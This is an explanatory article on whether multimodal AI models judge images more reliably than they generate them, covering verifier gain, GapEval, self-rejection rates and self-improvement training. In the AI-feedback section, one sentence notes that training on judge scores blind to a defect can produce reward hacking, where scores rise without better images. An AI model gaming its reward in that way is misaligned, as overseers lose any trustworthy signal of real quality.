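# Whether Multimodal Models Judge Images More Easily Than They Generate Them

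## The assumption that judging is easier, and the models it concerns

Multimodal models are AI systems that handle images as well as text. Some draw a picture from a written description, some answer questions about a picture, and some do both. Developers often use one of these models to check pictures drawn by the same model or another one, assuming that checking an image is easier than making one.

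Image generators have drawn hands with six fingers for years. *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes prompts such as "A single human hand, front view, all fingers in frame and visible", and treats any result with six or more fingers as an error, because a real photograph can hide a finger but will hardly ever show an extra one. A person who cannot draw hands could still tell at a glance that a six-fingered hand is not normal. If models are like people in this respect, a model shown its own pictures could discard the bad hands without anyone having to check them.

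Whether models find judging images easy, as people do, depends on the model and apparently on the attempt. AGI Friday's *Fable Falls On Its Face*, a newsletter post from August 2026, retested models on a picture of a hand that had fooled leading models a year earlier. OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini now counted the fingers correctly, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did not. However, one reader commented that Fable 5 got the count right at every effort setting, and another comment quotes an answer from Claude Opus 5 that counts six digits and locates the extra one. This is an informal test of one picture, but it shows that models do not always find judging an image easy.

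### What the models take in and put out

A text-to-image generator takes a written prompt and returns an image. Many generators work by diffusion. In training, developers add random noise to real images, and the network learns to predict the noise to remove. To make a new image, the system starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, guided by the prompt at each step, so all parts of the image sharpen together.

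Other generators produce images token by token, the way chatbots write text. A separate component first turns images into sequences of codes, called tokens, from a fixed vocabulary. The model then predicts each token of a new image from the prompt and the tokens already in place, and a decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. Google's small open model Gemma 3 4B is a typical case, which Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, describe in detail. The system resizes each picture to 896 by 896 pixels, and an encoder cuts it into 4,096 patches and pools those into 256 image tokens. These join the tokens of the user's question, and a language model produces the answer. By simple division, each image token stands for a square 56 pixels on a side, which can be wider than a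 finger. (The encoder also passes information between squares, so this is no hard limit on what the model can make out.)

A unified multimodal model both interprets and generates images. *UniCorn* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defines understanding as going from image to text and generation as going from text to image. The parts of the model that perform these tasks are called the understanding branch and the generation branch. Models vary a good deal in how much the two branches have in common. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) distinguishes models such as Janus-Pro, which generate images token by token, from models such as Qwen-Image and BLIP3-o, in which a language model passes its internal results to a diffusion model. BAGEL uses another design, in which a single transformer (the network type behind most language models) closely integrates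 the two functions.

Any of these models that can read an image can serve as a judge, meaning a model that scores, compares, or accepts and rejects images. *Think Before You Score* (2026) represents this task as a function, f(s, c, o) → r, where s is the scoring instructions, c the prompt, o the image and r the resulting score. To produce the score, a judge must work out what the prompt requires, decide what to check, inspect the image, and combine the observations into a number. Deciding what to check is difficult because prompts leave so much unstated. A prompt for "a hand" does not mention five fingers, so comparing the image only with the words of the prompt would not lead a judge to count them. Prompts also almost never mention artifacts, the visible defects that a generator leaves behind, such as extra fingers, melted objects and broken letters.

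### The case for the assumption

The idea that judging is easier than generating comes from outside the study of images. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives the example of sudoku, where solving a puzzle takes many attempts but checking a filled grid is trivial. Computer scientists have a formal version of the idea. The class NP contains the problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and most computer scientists believe that many of them cannot be solved quickly.

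Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that the principle holds very widely. Buyers compare smartphones they could never build. A paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS takes upwards of 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, and yet separate review committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time. (The conference turns down most papers, so two committees would agree fairly often by luck.)

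Pictures seem to fit the pattern that judging is easier than generating. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates three kinds of gap between generating and verifying. The first is computational, as in NP. The second is factual, as when someone recognizes a name but cannot recall it. The third is aesthetic, as when people recognize the beauty of the Sistine Chapel but could not paint it or even explain what makes it great.

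Another argument is that a judge has much less to produce than a generator. A color image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels consists of about three million numbers, and the generator has to choose all of them so that they form a coherent image. The judge returns one word or one score. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes generation as a search for a good output in a vast space of possible ones, whereas a judge only has to compress one output into a verdict.

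The factual kind has some experimental support. Davidson and colleagues trained eight language models on invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models could recognize the right answer before they could produce it. When the researchers then trained them on unrelated material, the models' ability to produce the answer fell sharply, while their ability to recognize it fell less. The tests involved only text and simple facts, so the result makes the assumption plausible for images but does not test it there.

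### The case against

Sudoku belongs to NP, which is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the example doesn't show how common such problems are. Plenty of tasks are harder to judge than to do. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Leike gives two more exceptions. It is easier to write your signature than to tell whether a given squiggle is yours, and it is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog but very hard to tell whether a block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog.

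*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains when judging can become harder than generating. If a question has a single right answer, finding it is at least as hard as checking it, since anyone who can find the answer can compare it with the candidate. As the number of right answers grows, generating gets easier because any one of them will do. Checking may not get easier, because the judge still has to separate the right answers from similar wrong ones. The difficulty of checking depends on how clearly the two can be separated, and a large number of right answers alone does not make it hard. There are infinitely many odd numbers, for example, but dividing by two shows whether any given number is odd.

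Judging images is not clearly easier than generating them. The prompt "a dog on a lawn" has a vast number of acceptable answers, and a generator needs to produce only one. It can use breeds, poses and lighting that were common in its training data. A judge must assess whatever image it is given, including kinds it handles badly, and one small fault in an otherwise perfect picture should change its verdict.

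This also weakens the argument from output size. A verdict is short, but a judge has to examine the whole image to reach it, so its chances of error accumulate across details just as a generator's do. Suppose a picture has 20 details that matter, and a generator gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others. About 67% of its pictures will be flawless. If a judge also reads each detail correctly 98% of the time and rejects any picture in which it sees a fault, it will catch nearly every flawed picture but also reject about 33% of the flawless ones.

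A uniform 98% probably overstates how well the judge does where details are unusual. When Yang and colleagues traced the computation inside Gemma 3 4B for a six-fingered hand, they found that the general look of a hand strongly activated internal features for "five". The model also had circuits for visual counting, but the stronger signal could override them. The tracing relied on human experts to label the circuits, and Gemma 3 4B is far smaller than the leading models, which may not all fail in the same way. Still, the finding suggests that the error arises because the model answers from what hands usually look like.

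How hard it is to judge an answer depends on how plausible the wrong candidates are. Davidson and colleagues point out that a model judging proposed capitals of France can reject "Banana" far more easily than "London". In images, a melted, seven-fingered hand is an obvious error like "Banana", but as generators improve, more of their remaining errors will presumably be plausible ones like "London". The same experiments on invented facts showed a second weakness in judging. When the researchers replaced the answer to a fact throughout the training text, the models switched to producing the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct.

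A theoretical result about text suggests that training on labeled errors might help. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) considers a learner that receives only valid statements from an unknown language and must determine whether a generator ever produces anything outside it. This is as hard as identifying the language itself, which is impossible in most cases. If the learner also receives examples labeled as invalid, detection is always possible. By analogy, a judge trained almost entirely on photographs of ordinary hands may also need to train on images of malformed hands, though pictures are not formal languages.

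Defenders of the assumption can reasonably reply that a judge does not have to settle every borderline case. It can reject any doubtful image and request another, which wastes only some image generation. This works when the judge is uncertain about the images it would otherwise misjudge, but not when it reports five fingers with full confidence on a hand that has a different number.

### Three comparisons that people confuse

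"Judging is easier than generating" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for another.

The most direct test of the assumption compares a model's judging with its own generating, and unified models are the natural place to make that comparison. Jin, Niu and colleagues (2025) report in *SRUM* that a unified model can often judge correctly whether an image matches a detailed prompt, yet fail to draw a faithful image from that prompt. Han and colleagues call this "conduction aphasia", after a speech disorder. Current unified models also did better at understanding than at generation on the benchmark *Uni-MMMU* (2025). However, the branches of a unified model may have separate parameters and separate training, so describing both abilities as the model's own needs some care.

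In practice, a generator is usually compared with a separate judge, and the result describes those two particular systems. A strong VLM may catch most of an old generator's errors and miss most of a new one's, but neither outcome is strong evidence about whether judging is easier in general. A paired judge, which comes from the same model as the generator or from the same developer's model family, is an intermediate case.

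The remaining comparison is between a model and a human. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner*, gave nine VLMs 3,594 true-or-false questions about visual material, from image-prompt matches to mazes and charts. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.745, against 0.932 for people and 0.5 for guessing. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* (June 2026) found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 consistently solved many image problems that had stumped the top models of the year before, though their geometric reasoning was still about level with that of young children. Such results matter to anyone who wants to replace human checkers, but they do not refute the assumption that judging is easier, since a model can judge much worse than a person and still judge better than it generates images. *The Generative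 AI Paradox* (2023), a well-known argument that models create more than they understand, also measures models against humans, and its image tests use separate models to generate and to judge.

### AI feedback

AI feedback means using a model's judgments in place of human ones to select or correct outputs or to train a model. The simplest form is best-of-N, in which a model generates N images and the judge picks the one it scores highest. A judge can also name a fault for the generator to fix, or provide judgments for training. In Han and colleagues' method, BAGEL writes its own prompts, generates eight images for each, scores them from 0 to 10 and trains on the best.

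Reinforcement learning trains the generator to produce images that the judge scores highly. The generator draws several images for a prompt, the judge scores each one, and the training procedure adjusts the generator's parameters to make high-scoring images more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Repeating this many times raises the average reward, the r in the formula above. *Learning to Generate via Understanding* (2026) takes the reward from the unified model's own understanding, with no outside judge, and reports that images improve steadily during training.

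Model judges are appealing because human labels are slow and expensive. Leike sees more at stake, because if evaluation is easier than generation, people with AI assistance can keep supervising AI systems as tasks get harder. But feedback can only correct errors that the judge detects. If a generator draws a sixth finger on 20% of its hands, and a perfect judge picks the best of eight independent attempts, the chosen hand will have a sixth finger about three times in a million. If the judge's scores are unrelated to the number of fingers, the chosen hand will have a sixth finger 20% of the time, however many attempts the generator makes. Training on those scores doesn't discourage sixth fingers, and it can lead to reward hacking, in which scores rise but the images don't improve.

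## How to measure which of the two is easier

A model's raw accuracies at judging and generating images are not directly comparable, because guessing succeeds far more often at judging. Suppose a unified model draws a correct image for 40% of prompts and correctly judges 70% of a set of images, half of them good and half bad. Flipping a coin would give the right verdict on about 50% of those images, while filling the canvas with random pixels would almost never satisfy a prompt. The model is therefore about 40% of the way from chance to perfect accuracy on both tasks.

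### Scores that guessing can reach

The usual correction for guessing is (s − c)/(1 − c), where s is the score and c is the score expected from guessing. A guesser then gets 0 and a perfect performer gets 1. In the true-or-false test from the previous section, the correction changes Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 0.745 to 0.49 and the human score from 0.932 to 0.86.

The value of c depends on the question. Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, taught unified models invented facts through pictures alone and then asked about them in words. A guess is right 50% of the time when the model must say which of two countries on a map is larger, 25% of the time when it must give a count from 2 to 5, and almost never when it must give the number on a player's jersey. BAGEL scored 24% on the size questions, which is well below the 50% expected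 from guessing and so is not evidence of partial knowledge.

Generators can also score higher by guessing if the prompt leaves few options. One task in *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* gives arbitrary rules (A stands for 1, and 1 stands for a cat) and asks for a picture of whatever A stands for. There are only two possible objects. After training on the harder versions, BAGEL ignored the rules and always drew the same object, which was right half the time. The researchers had planned for this by testing prompts in pairs, with the same rules but different answers, and counting a success only when both images were right. Under this scoring, a model that always draws the same object gets zero, and one that picks at random gets 25%.

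The value of c depends on the mix of images as well as the question. If 90% of the images in a test are good, a judge that accepts everything is right 90% of the time. Even after correcting for guessing, one score counts verdicts and the other counts pictures, so there is no obvious reason to treat 0.4 on one as equal to 0.4 on the other, as the opening example did. It is more useful to measure the judge by how much it changes the generator's own score.

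### What a judge adds to a generator

Take a generator whose images are good a share p of the time, and a judge that accepts or rejects each one. Let a be the share of good images that the judge accepts, and b the share of bad images that it accepts. Every image falls into one of four cells:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Good image | pa | p(1 − a) |
| Bad image | (1 − p)b | (1 − p)(1 − b) |

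If "bad" means the image has a defect, then a is the judge's specificity, the share of defect-free images it leaves unflagged. Its recall, the share of defective images it flags, is 1 − b.

The left-hand column holds the accepted images, which make up pa + (1 − p)b of the total. Dividing the good ones by that sum gives the share of good images among those accepted:

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

With p = 0.7, a thousand images include 700 good ones and 300 bad ones. A judge with a = 0.9 and b = 0.3 accepts 630 of the good images and 90 of the bad, so 87.5% of the accepted images (630 out of 720) are good. If b is 0.9 instead, the judge accepts 630 good images and 270 bad ones. Only 70% of the accepted images are then good, the same share as the generator produced alone, so this judge is useless even though it accepts 90% of the good images.

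Subtracting p from the result gives the judge's gain, which is 17.5 points in the first case and zero in the second. The gain is a good practical test of whether a judge helps, and it is positive whenever a is larger than b. A judge that ignores the image, whether it accepts at random or accepts everything, has a equal to b and gains nothing, so the chance level is zero for any mix of images. In terms of odds, acceptance simply multiplies the odds that an image is good by a/b. In the first case, the odds rise from 7:3 to 7:1.

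Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use the same quantity for language models and call it verifier gain. To check that it predicts real improvements, they paired 12 models as generators with the same 12 as judges, and had each generator keep answering until the judge accepted an answer or it had made ten attempts. The measured improvement tracked the predicted gain, more closely with ten attempts than with three. Models that solved more problems judged more accurately but gained no more from judging their own answers. Strong models tended to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and the gains were largest when the judge came from a different family. The tests covered text problems such as mathematics and sudoku, so the pattern may not carry over to images.

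A judge's accuracy can be a bad guide to its gain. A strict judge with a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, working on the same thousand images, is right about only 62% of them, which is worse than accepting everything. But 92% of the images it accepts are good. The generator has to draw about 2.6 images for each accepted one, compared with 1.4 for the first judge, so the strict judge is the better choice when generating extra images takes little compute.

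The formula assumes that the generator can keep trying. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, works out what happens when it can't. Suppose the generator draws N images, and the system submits one of the accepted ones at random, or nothing if the judge rejects them all. The chance of submitting a good image is the share from the formula multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s is the share of images the judge accepts. For the first judge this comes to 63% with one image, 81% with two and 86% with three, and it can't exceed 87.5% however many images are drawn. With only one image, using the judge is worse than using no judge, because it sometimes leaves nothing to submit.

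Asking for several verdicts on each image raises that ceiling only if it raises a/b. If the first judge's verdicts were independent, a majority of three would accept 97% of good images and 22% of bad ones, raising the ceiling to 91%. But judges tend to repeat their mistakes. Iyengar reports that on one mathematics benchmark, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight language-model judges.

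The result also depends on how researchers average the rates. Suppose 90% of images are good for an easy prompt and 10% for a hard one, and a judge accepts 90% of images for the first and 10% for the second without looking at them. Over both prompts together, a is 82% and b is 18%, an apparent gain of 32 points. That gain is real for someone filtering a mixed collection, but the judge doesn't help someone choose among images made from the same prompt. Iyengar found a milder version of this problem in software tasks, where a judge's scores separated right answers from wrong ones better across all tasks (0.79, where guessing gets 0.5) than within a task (0.75).

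Finally, the gain is specific to one generator and one judge. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, it is 17.5 points for a generator that succeeds 70% of the time but only about 3 points for one that succeeds 95% of the time, because the stronger generator makes few errors for the judge to reject. b will probably rise as the remaining errors become more plausible. Iyengar confirms this for computer code, where imperfect checks were more likely to pass a wrong program if it came from a stronger generator.

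### GapEval

Another approach is to put the same question to both branches of a unified model. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces GapEval, a benchmark of 646 questions that a model can answer either in words or with an image. Each question has two prompts with the same meaning, such as "Who is he?" and "Generate an image of him."

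The questions fall into four categories. A world-knowledge question might ask which animal cancer researchers commonly use because it is genetically similar to humans, and the model must name or draw a mouse. A counting question might show three ducks and two birds, and the model must swap the quantities. In an instruction-following question, the model must change a picture, for example by removing a fruit knife from a kitchen scene, and describe or draw the result. The reasoning questions include physics, logic puzzles and exam questions.

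Each model answered every question ten times in each form. GPT-5-mini marked the answers right or wrong against a reference and agreed with human markers on 92% of a sample of 200. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in words, then as images, for six of the eleven unified models tested.

| Model | World knowledge | Counting | Instruction following | Reasoning | Gap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
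| BAGEL | 88.2 / 58.5 | 17.0 / 8.4 | 59.2 / 75.7 | 35.7 / 5.4 | 71.5 |
| OneCAT | 88.3 / 62.9 | 9.0 / 9.8 | 50.0 / 41.2 | 20.7 / 1.6 | 54.7 |
| OmniGen2 | 86.2 / 35.5 | 9.3 / 3.5 | 9.6 / 55.6 | 17.2 / 4.4 | 89.5 |
| UniWorld-V1 | 93.3 / 92.7 | 10.6 / 3.6 | 62.1 / 46.6 | 36.8 / 1.4 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 94.6 / 62.6 | 19.0 / 1.0 | 73.4 / 77.7 | 61.3 / 30.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 95.9 / 68.0 | 25.0 / 10.0 | 95.7 / 90.4 | 73.0 / 56.1 | 50.6 |

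All eleven models did better when answering in words on world knowledge and reasoning, and all but OneCAT did on counting too. The models are from 2025, so their scores are probably out of date.

Instruction following is the exception. BAGEL, OmniGen2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image did better with images than with text, OmniGen2 by 46 points. This is probably because developers train these models to edit pictures, while the text version is an unusual task in which the model has to describe a picture that doesn't exist yet. In one wrong answer that Wang and colleagues reproduce, the model describes the original kitchen, with the knife still on the board.

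The image scores also mix two abilities, because the model has to work out the answer before it can draw it. *RealUnify* (Shi, Dong and colleagues, 2025) separated the two with prompts that require reasoning before drawing. BAGEL's score rose from 32.7% to 47.7% when it first solved the problem in text and then drew from that solution. So some of its failures came less from drawing than from not using what it could work out.

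At least one of GapEval's reasoning questions instead favors image generation. In the text version, the model has to work out what happens to the water in a U-shaped tube when wind blows over the right-hand side. The image prompt includes the answer, that the water rises on the right, so the model only has to draw it. If many questions are like this, the real deficit in reasoning through images is larger than the measured one.

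Wang and colleagues condense each model's results into a gap score from 0 to 100. They use item response theory, which test designers developed to separate a candidate's ability from the difficulty of the test. Each model has one ability θ for text and another for images, and each form of answer has a difficulty β. The probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β)). The researchers fit these values to all the models' results together, take the difference Δ between a model's two abilities, and multiply |Δ|/(1 + |Δ|) by 100 to get the gap score.

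They then adjust the gap for questions that the model fails in both forms or gets right in both. If f is the share it fails in both, and s now stands for the share it gets right in both, they add 2f − 2s to the log-odds of the gap. For example, an initial gap of 50 becomes 83 for a model that fails 80% of questions in both forms and gets 2% right in both. It becomes 17 if those two shares are reversed.

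The gap score is a poorer guide to which form is easier than the percentages in the table, because it discards the direction of the difference and penalizes models that are equally bad at both. For example, OneCAT's two counting scores are less than a point apart, yet its gap score for counting is 62. The data also don't determine how large Δ is, because in the published equations, adding the same constant to every model's text ability, to the average text ability and to the text difficulty leaves the fit unchanged. Gap scores based on a second marker, Gemini 3 Flash, correlated at 0.97 with the original ones, but this only shows that the two markers mostly agree.

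### Changing knowledge on one side only

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the two branches use the same knowledge. They took about 50 pairs of everyday objects, such as a boat and a car, and trained models on swapped labels. In the understanding training, a model learned to answer "car" when it saw a boat. In the generation training, it learned to draw a car when asked for a boat. If the branches shared knowledge, training either one should have changed the other.

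Training one branch mostly did not improve the other. Training on the understanding side sharply raised understanding scores on the new labels (the reported figures are 0.62 for BAGEL and 0.56 for OmniGen2) and left generation nearly unchanged. Training on the generation side showed the reverse pattern, with a reported figure of 0.89 for Show-o. A second experiment taught the models about 100 obscure landmarks, people and organisms that they could previously neither recognize nor draw. A little of this new knowledge transferred between the branches.

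Learning speed may be a more direct measure of which task is easier. Show-o's understanding of the swapped labels leveled off at around 0.8 after a few thousand training steps, while its generation took far longer to approach that level. This fits the view that recognizing is easier to learn than drawing, at least for whole objects. However, the experiments were small, with only a fifth of the roughly 100 items held back for testing. BAGEL's result is also harder to interpret than the others, because training it only on understanding or only on generation destroyed its ability to do the other, and the researchers had to mix in ordinary training data to prevent this.

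Larger experiments point the same way. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, edited 2,971 facts in the text side of unified models, for example so that apples are blue, and then asked for pictures. The most successful combination of model and editing method produced the new fact in 76% of text tests but only 18.5% of images. The text test was lenient, since it checked only the first token of the answer. Having the model state the relevant fact before drawing helped every combination, and raised Ovis-U1 from 9.7% to 28.3%. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* reports a similar result for BAGEL, which was taught about invented people and their favorite fruits. It drew the right thing 6% of the time, and 44% when it reasoned in words first.

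A model can also fail to express in words what it can draw correctly. In the experiment with invented facts, Li and colleagues found that SenseNova-U1 drew the right number on a player's jersey 88% of the time, but never gave the right number in words. Over all seven kinds of fact, it was right in 61% of images and 20% of text answers, where guessing gets 16%. This separation may depend on how developers train the model. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that understanding and generation help each other when training combines tasks that need the same knowledge, such as solving geometry problems and drawing geometric diagrams.

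Separate knowledge can both help and hurt a paired judge. A judge that has never learned a player's number can't confirm that the generator drew it correctly, which tends to lower a. But a judge that doesn't share the generator's mistakes can catch them more easily, which lowers b. For example, the understanding branch can reject blue apples if only the generation branch has learned that apples are blue, but not if both branches have.

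### Answering a question and judging an image

GapEval compares two ways of answering a question, but the model never has to judge whether a finished image is right, so it measures neither a nor b. A model can be good at answering the question and bad at judging the image, or the reverse. For example, it may know that the answer is a mouse but miss the fifth leg on the mouse it has drawn. It may also be unable to describe a kitchen without its knife, but see at once that the knife is still there in the edited picture.

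*Unison* (Liu, Shuai and colleagues, 2026) comes somewhat closer, with a consistency test that does involve reading an image. The model answers questions about a picture, then draws its own from the caption, and a separate judge answers the same questions about the drawing. But people had checked that the original pictures matched their captions, so there are no bad images on which to measure b.

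Measuring both rates requires finished images of both kinds and a reliable record of which are which. A few tests at least show models finished images. In the selective and interrogative tests in *The Generative AI Paradox*, for example, a model picks the right image from several or answers questions about one. The non-unification score is the share of a unified model's own images that it rejects. This share is the sum of the two right-hand cells of the table, so someone still has to find out how many of the rejected images were bad.

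## Unified models that reject their own images

The best evidence that models judge images better than they generate them comes from unified models that reject their own images. In *Turning Internal Gap into Self-Improvement*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six of these models 1,406 prompts. Each model generated an image for each prompt, and its understanding branch then answered yes or no to whether the image matched the prompt. VILA-U had the highest non-unification score, the share of images that got a no, at 58%.

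### What the models rejected

The prompts came from three existing benchmarks and had three levels of difficulty. Easy prompts name one or two objects, sometimes with their colors, such as a red cake and a purple chair. Medium prompts specify textures, positions or several details at once, such as a cat on top of a sofa. Hard prompts imply the important detail without stating it. A correct image of an ice block at 60 °C shows the ice melting, and a correct image of a sweetgum tree in winter shows bare branches.

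Han and colleagues separated the difficulty levels because difficulty distorts the score. Almost any model can draw a cat, so even a weak generator seems to agree with its judge on such prompts. Rejections generally rose with difficulty, but not for every model. Janus-Pro rejected 43% of its images for texture prompts and 31% for position prompts, but only 2% to 5% for physics, chemistry and biology prompts. The low rates on science prompts more likely reflect missing knowledge than better drawing, since a model that doesn't know what something should look like would neither draw it correctly nor notice the mistake.

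A low score is ambiguous because a model can get one either by drawing well or by accepting every image. Show-o and EMU3 scored low, while BAGEL and BLIP3-o, which are newer and generally stronger, scored higher.

### Whether the rejections were right

A rejection can mean that the generation branch generated a bad image or that the understanding branch misjudged a good one. To find out which, Han and colleagues showed the rejected images to a larger VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. At each level of difficulty, it agreed with more than half of every model's rejections, and sometimes with all of them. The researchers concluded that the gap comes mainly from weak generation. Human checkers gave similar results, differing from the VLM by an average of 1 percentage point on easy prompts, 8 on medium ones and 20 on hard ones.

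There were exceptions within the levels. On biology prompts, the larger VLM agreed with almost none of the rejections by Janus-Pro and VILA-U, though for Janus-Pro that means only three images out of 60. BLIP3-o reads images with a model from the Qwen2.5-VL family, so it may share some mistakes with the VLM that checked it.

A bigger problem is that 50% agreement can be worse than chance. If 80% of a model's images are bad, about 80% of a random judge's rejections will be correct. A judge shows skill only if its rejections contain a larger share of bad images than the whole set. In the notation of the previous section, this happens exactly when a, the share of good images accepted, is larger than b, the share of bad images accepted. So 50% agreement is good evidence of skill on easy prompts, where most images are right, but weak evidence on hard ones.

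The check also covers only rejected images, so it misses bad images that the judge accepted. Suppose a model draws 400 good images and 600 bad ones, and its judge accepts all the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. The judge rejects 60 images, all of them bad, and scores 100% on the check. But it has accepted 540 bad images, so judging raises the share of good images only from 40% to 43%.

Other results from the same work show something like this. For two of the models, Han and colleagues report the share of images that are right on GenEval and the share that the model rejects. GenEval is a benchmark that uses object detectors to check images of simple scenes. Dividing the share rejected by the share wrong gives the model's highest possible recall as a judge, which it would reach only if every rejected image were wrong.

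| Prompt type | Janus-Pro: wrong / rejected | Highest possible recall | Show-o: wrong / rejected | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 14% / 4% | 29% | 19% / 2% | 11% |
| Counting | 39% / 3% | 6% | 24% / 3% | 11% |
| Colors | 16% / 2% | 13% | 15% / 0% | 0% |
| Position | 25% / 5% | 20% | 72% / 2% | 3% |
| Color of each of two objects | 29% / 20% | 69% | 47% / 0% | 0% |

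Show-o's non-unification score is therefore low because the model accepts nearly every image it generates. When prompts specified a color for each of two objects, only 53% of its images got both colors right, but it rejected none of them, so filtering by its own judgments would not have improved accuracy. Janus-Pro did much better on the same prompts. 71% of its images were right, and keeping only those it accepted would raise that to 89% if all its rejections were correct, or 76% if only half were. On counting prompts, however, Janus-Pro missed at least 94% of the errors.

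The detectors sometimes mark correct images as wrong. But even if half of Janus-Pro's counting errors were false alarms by the detector, Janus-Pro would have rejected at most 13% of the real ones. A rejection by one of these models is some evidence that an image is wrong, especially about colors, but an acceptance is little evidence that it is right.

### Turning rejections into training data

A judge that misses most errors can still help a generator improve, because training needs only some images that are better than the generator's average. Han and colleagues tested this on Janus-Pro and Show-o with about 6,000 prompts from T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark of prompts that combine objects, attributes and relations. The procedure has four steps:

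1. The generation branch draws ten images for a prompt.
2. The understanding branch reads each image with the prompt and gives a score of 1 if the image fits and 0 if it doesn't fully fit. The researchers record the probability it assigns to each score.
3. The image with the highest probability of a 1 becomes the chosen image, and the one with the highest probability of a 0 becomes the rejected image. If the judge accepts none of the ten, the prompt goes into a discard pool.
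4. The researchers train the language model that the two branches share, either on the chosen images alone or on pairs of chosen and rejected images.

Training on the chosen images alone is ordinary fine-tuning, which makes those images more likely for the same prompt. Training on pairs uses direct preference optimization (DPO). Its loss is −log σ(β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻)), where Δ⁺ is the rise in the chosen image's log-probability since training began, Δ⁻ is the same for the rejected image, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant, here 0.01. The loss falls when the chosen image gains more log-probability than the rejected one. Han and colleagues added a term that rewards the chosen image directly.

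Fine-tuning raised Janus-Pro's average on T2I-CompBench++ from 35.2 to 43.3, as measured by the benchmark's automatic metrics. The largest gain was 20 points, on color prompts, where the non-unification score also fell by 16 points. Scores on prompts about actions and other non-spatial relations hardly changed. Janus-Pro's new average slightly exceeded the 42.2 of T2I-R1, a version of Janus-Pro that other researchers trained with several outside reward models. Show-o improved from 49.7 to 52.7. It rejects so few of its own images that its 6,000 prompts yielded only 226 training examples.

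DPO on the same verdicts raised Janus-Pro's average only slightly, to 35.4. The gains from fine-tuning also transferred poorly to GenEval, where the average rose from 79.4 to 79.9. On prompts that give each of two objects a color, Janus-Pro's rejections fell from 20% to 13%, but its correct images also fell, from 71% to 65%. With 100 prompts, the six-point drop in correct images could be chance. Still, the example shows why a lower non-unification score doesn't prove that the images are better.

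The training also changed the judge, because the two branches share a language model. Han and colleagues measured the effect using images from the model before this training, looking at those on which the old and new judges disagreed. Qwen2.5-VL-72B agreed with Janus-Pro's new judge 58% of the time on average, and more than half the time on five of six prompt types, but only 27% of the time on spatial prompts. About 80% of the improvements corrected the old judge's acceptance of a bad image, an error that the agreement check can't detect.

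According to the researchers' mathematical explanation, training a model to generate images can improve its judging because a training step that makes a bad image less likely for a prompt also makes the model less likely to match that image with that prompt, provided the training data contain something similar. The corrected images did tend to have close matches among the training prompts. If this explanation is right, judging should improve mainly on the kinds of prompts used in training. However, the researchers tested the explanation only indirectly, using the similarity of prompts and images as a proxy for the quantity in their equations.

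Halfway through training, the researchers also retried the discarded prompts. The improved generator with the old judge recovered 603, the old generator with the improved judge recovered 649, and the improved generator and judge together recovered 1,091. Adding these prompts raised Janus-Pro's average a little further, to 44.2.

### Other ways to reward a model with its own judgment

A single yes or no per image doesn't show which part was wrong. *SRUM*, by Jin and colleagues, gives BAGEL more detailed feedback. BAGEL reasons in words and draws an image, then a separate segmentation model proposes boxes around the objects. BAGEL's understanding branch scores the layout of the whole image and the contents of each box, all on a scale from −1 to 1. For the prompt "a microwave hidden by a horse", the layout got 1.00, the horse 0.95, the microwave 0.50 and the floor 0.

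Training combines these scores into a weight on each region's error. Let R be the region's score and α the layout score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 so that two negative scores can't multiply into a positive one. Together, the two parts of the training loss give a weight of αR + 0.5. The generator learns to reproduce regions with positive weights and avoid those with negative weights. When the layout is perfect, the horse gets a weight of 1.45, and a badly deformed object with a score of −0.9 would get −0.4. But if α is only 0.5, the deformed object gets 0.05, so the generator still learns, very weakly, to reproduce it.

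In *UniCorn*, by Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), described in the first section, BAGEL acts as proposer, solver and judge and trains on the best of its own images. The proposer writes prompts in ten categories, and the judge reasons through the criteria for the category before giving a score. The method drops any prompt whose best image scores below 7 out of 10. BAGEL also uses examples from this process to train on three other tasks: recovering the prompt from an image, predicting the judge's verdict, and turning a low-scoring image into a high-scoring one.

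*LatentUM* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) turns a prompt such as "five black teddy bears" into multiple-choice questions about whether the teddy bears exist, how many there are and what color they are. The understanding branch assigns a probability to the right answer to each question. The reward is the product of those probabilities, so the generator can't make up for a wrong count with a perfect color. If all three probabilities are 0.9, the reward is 0.73. If the probability for the count drops to 0.1, the reward drops to 0.08, while the average would only drop to 0.63.

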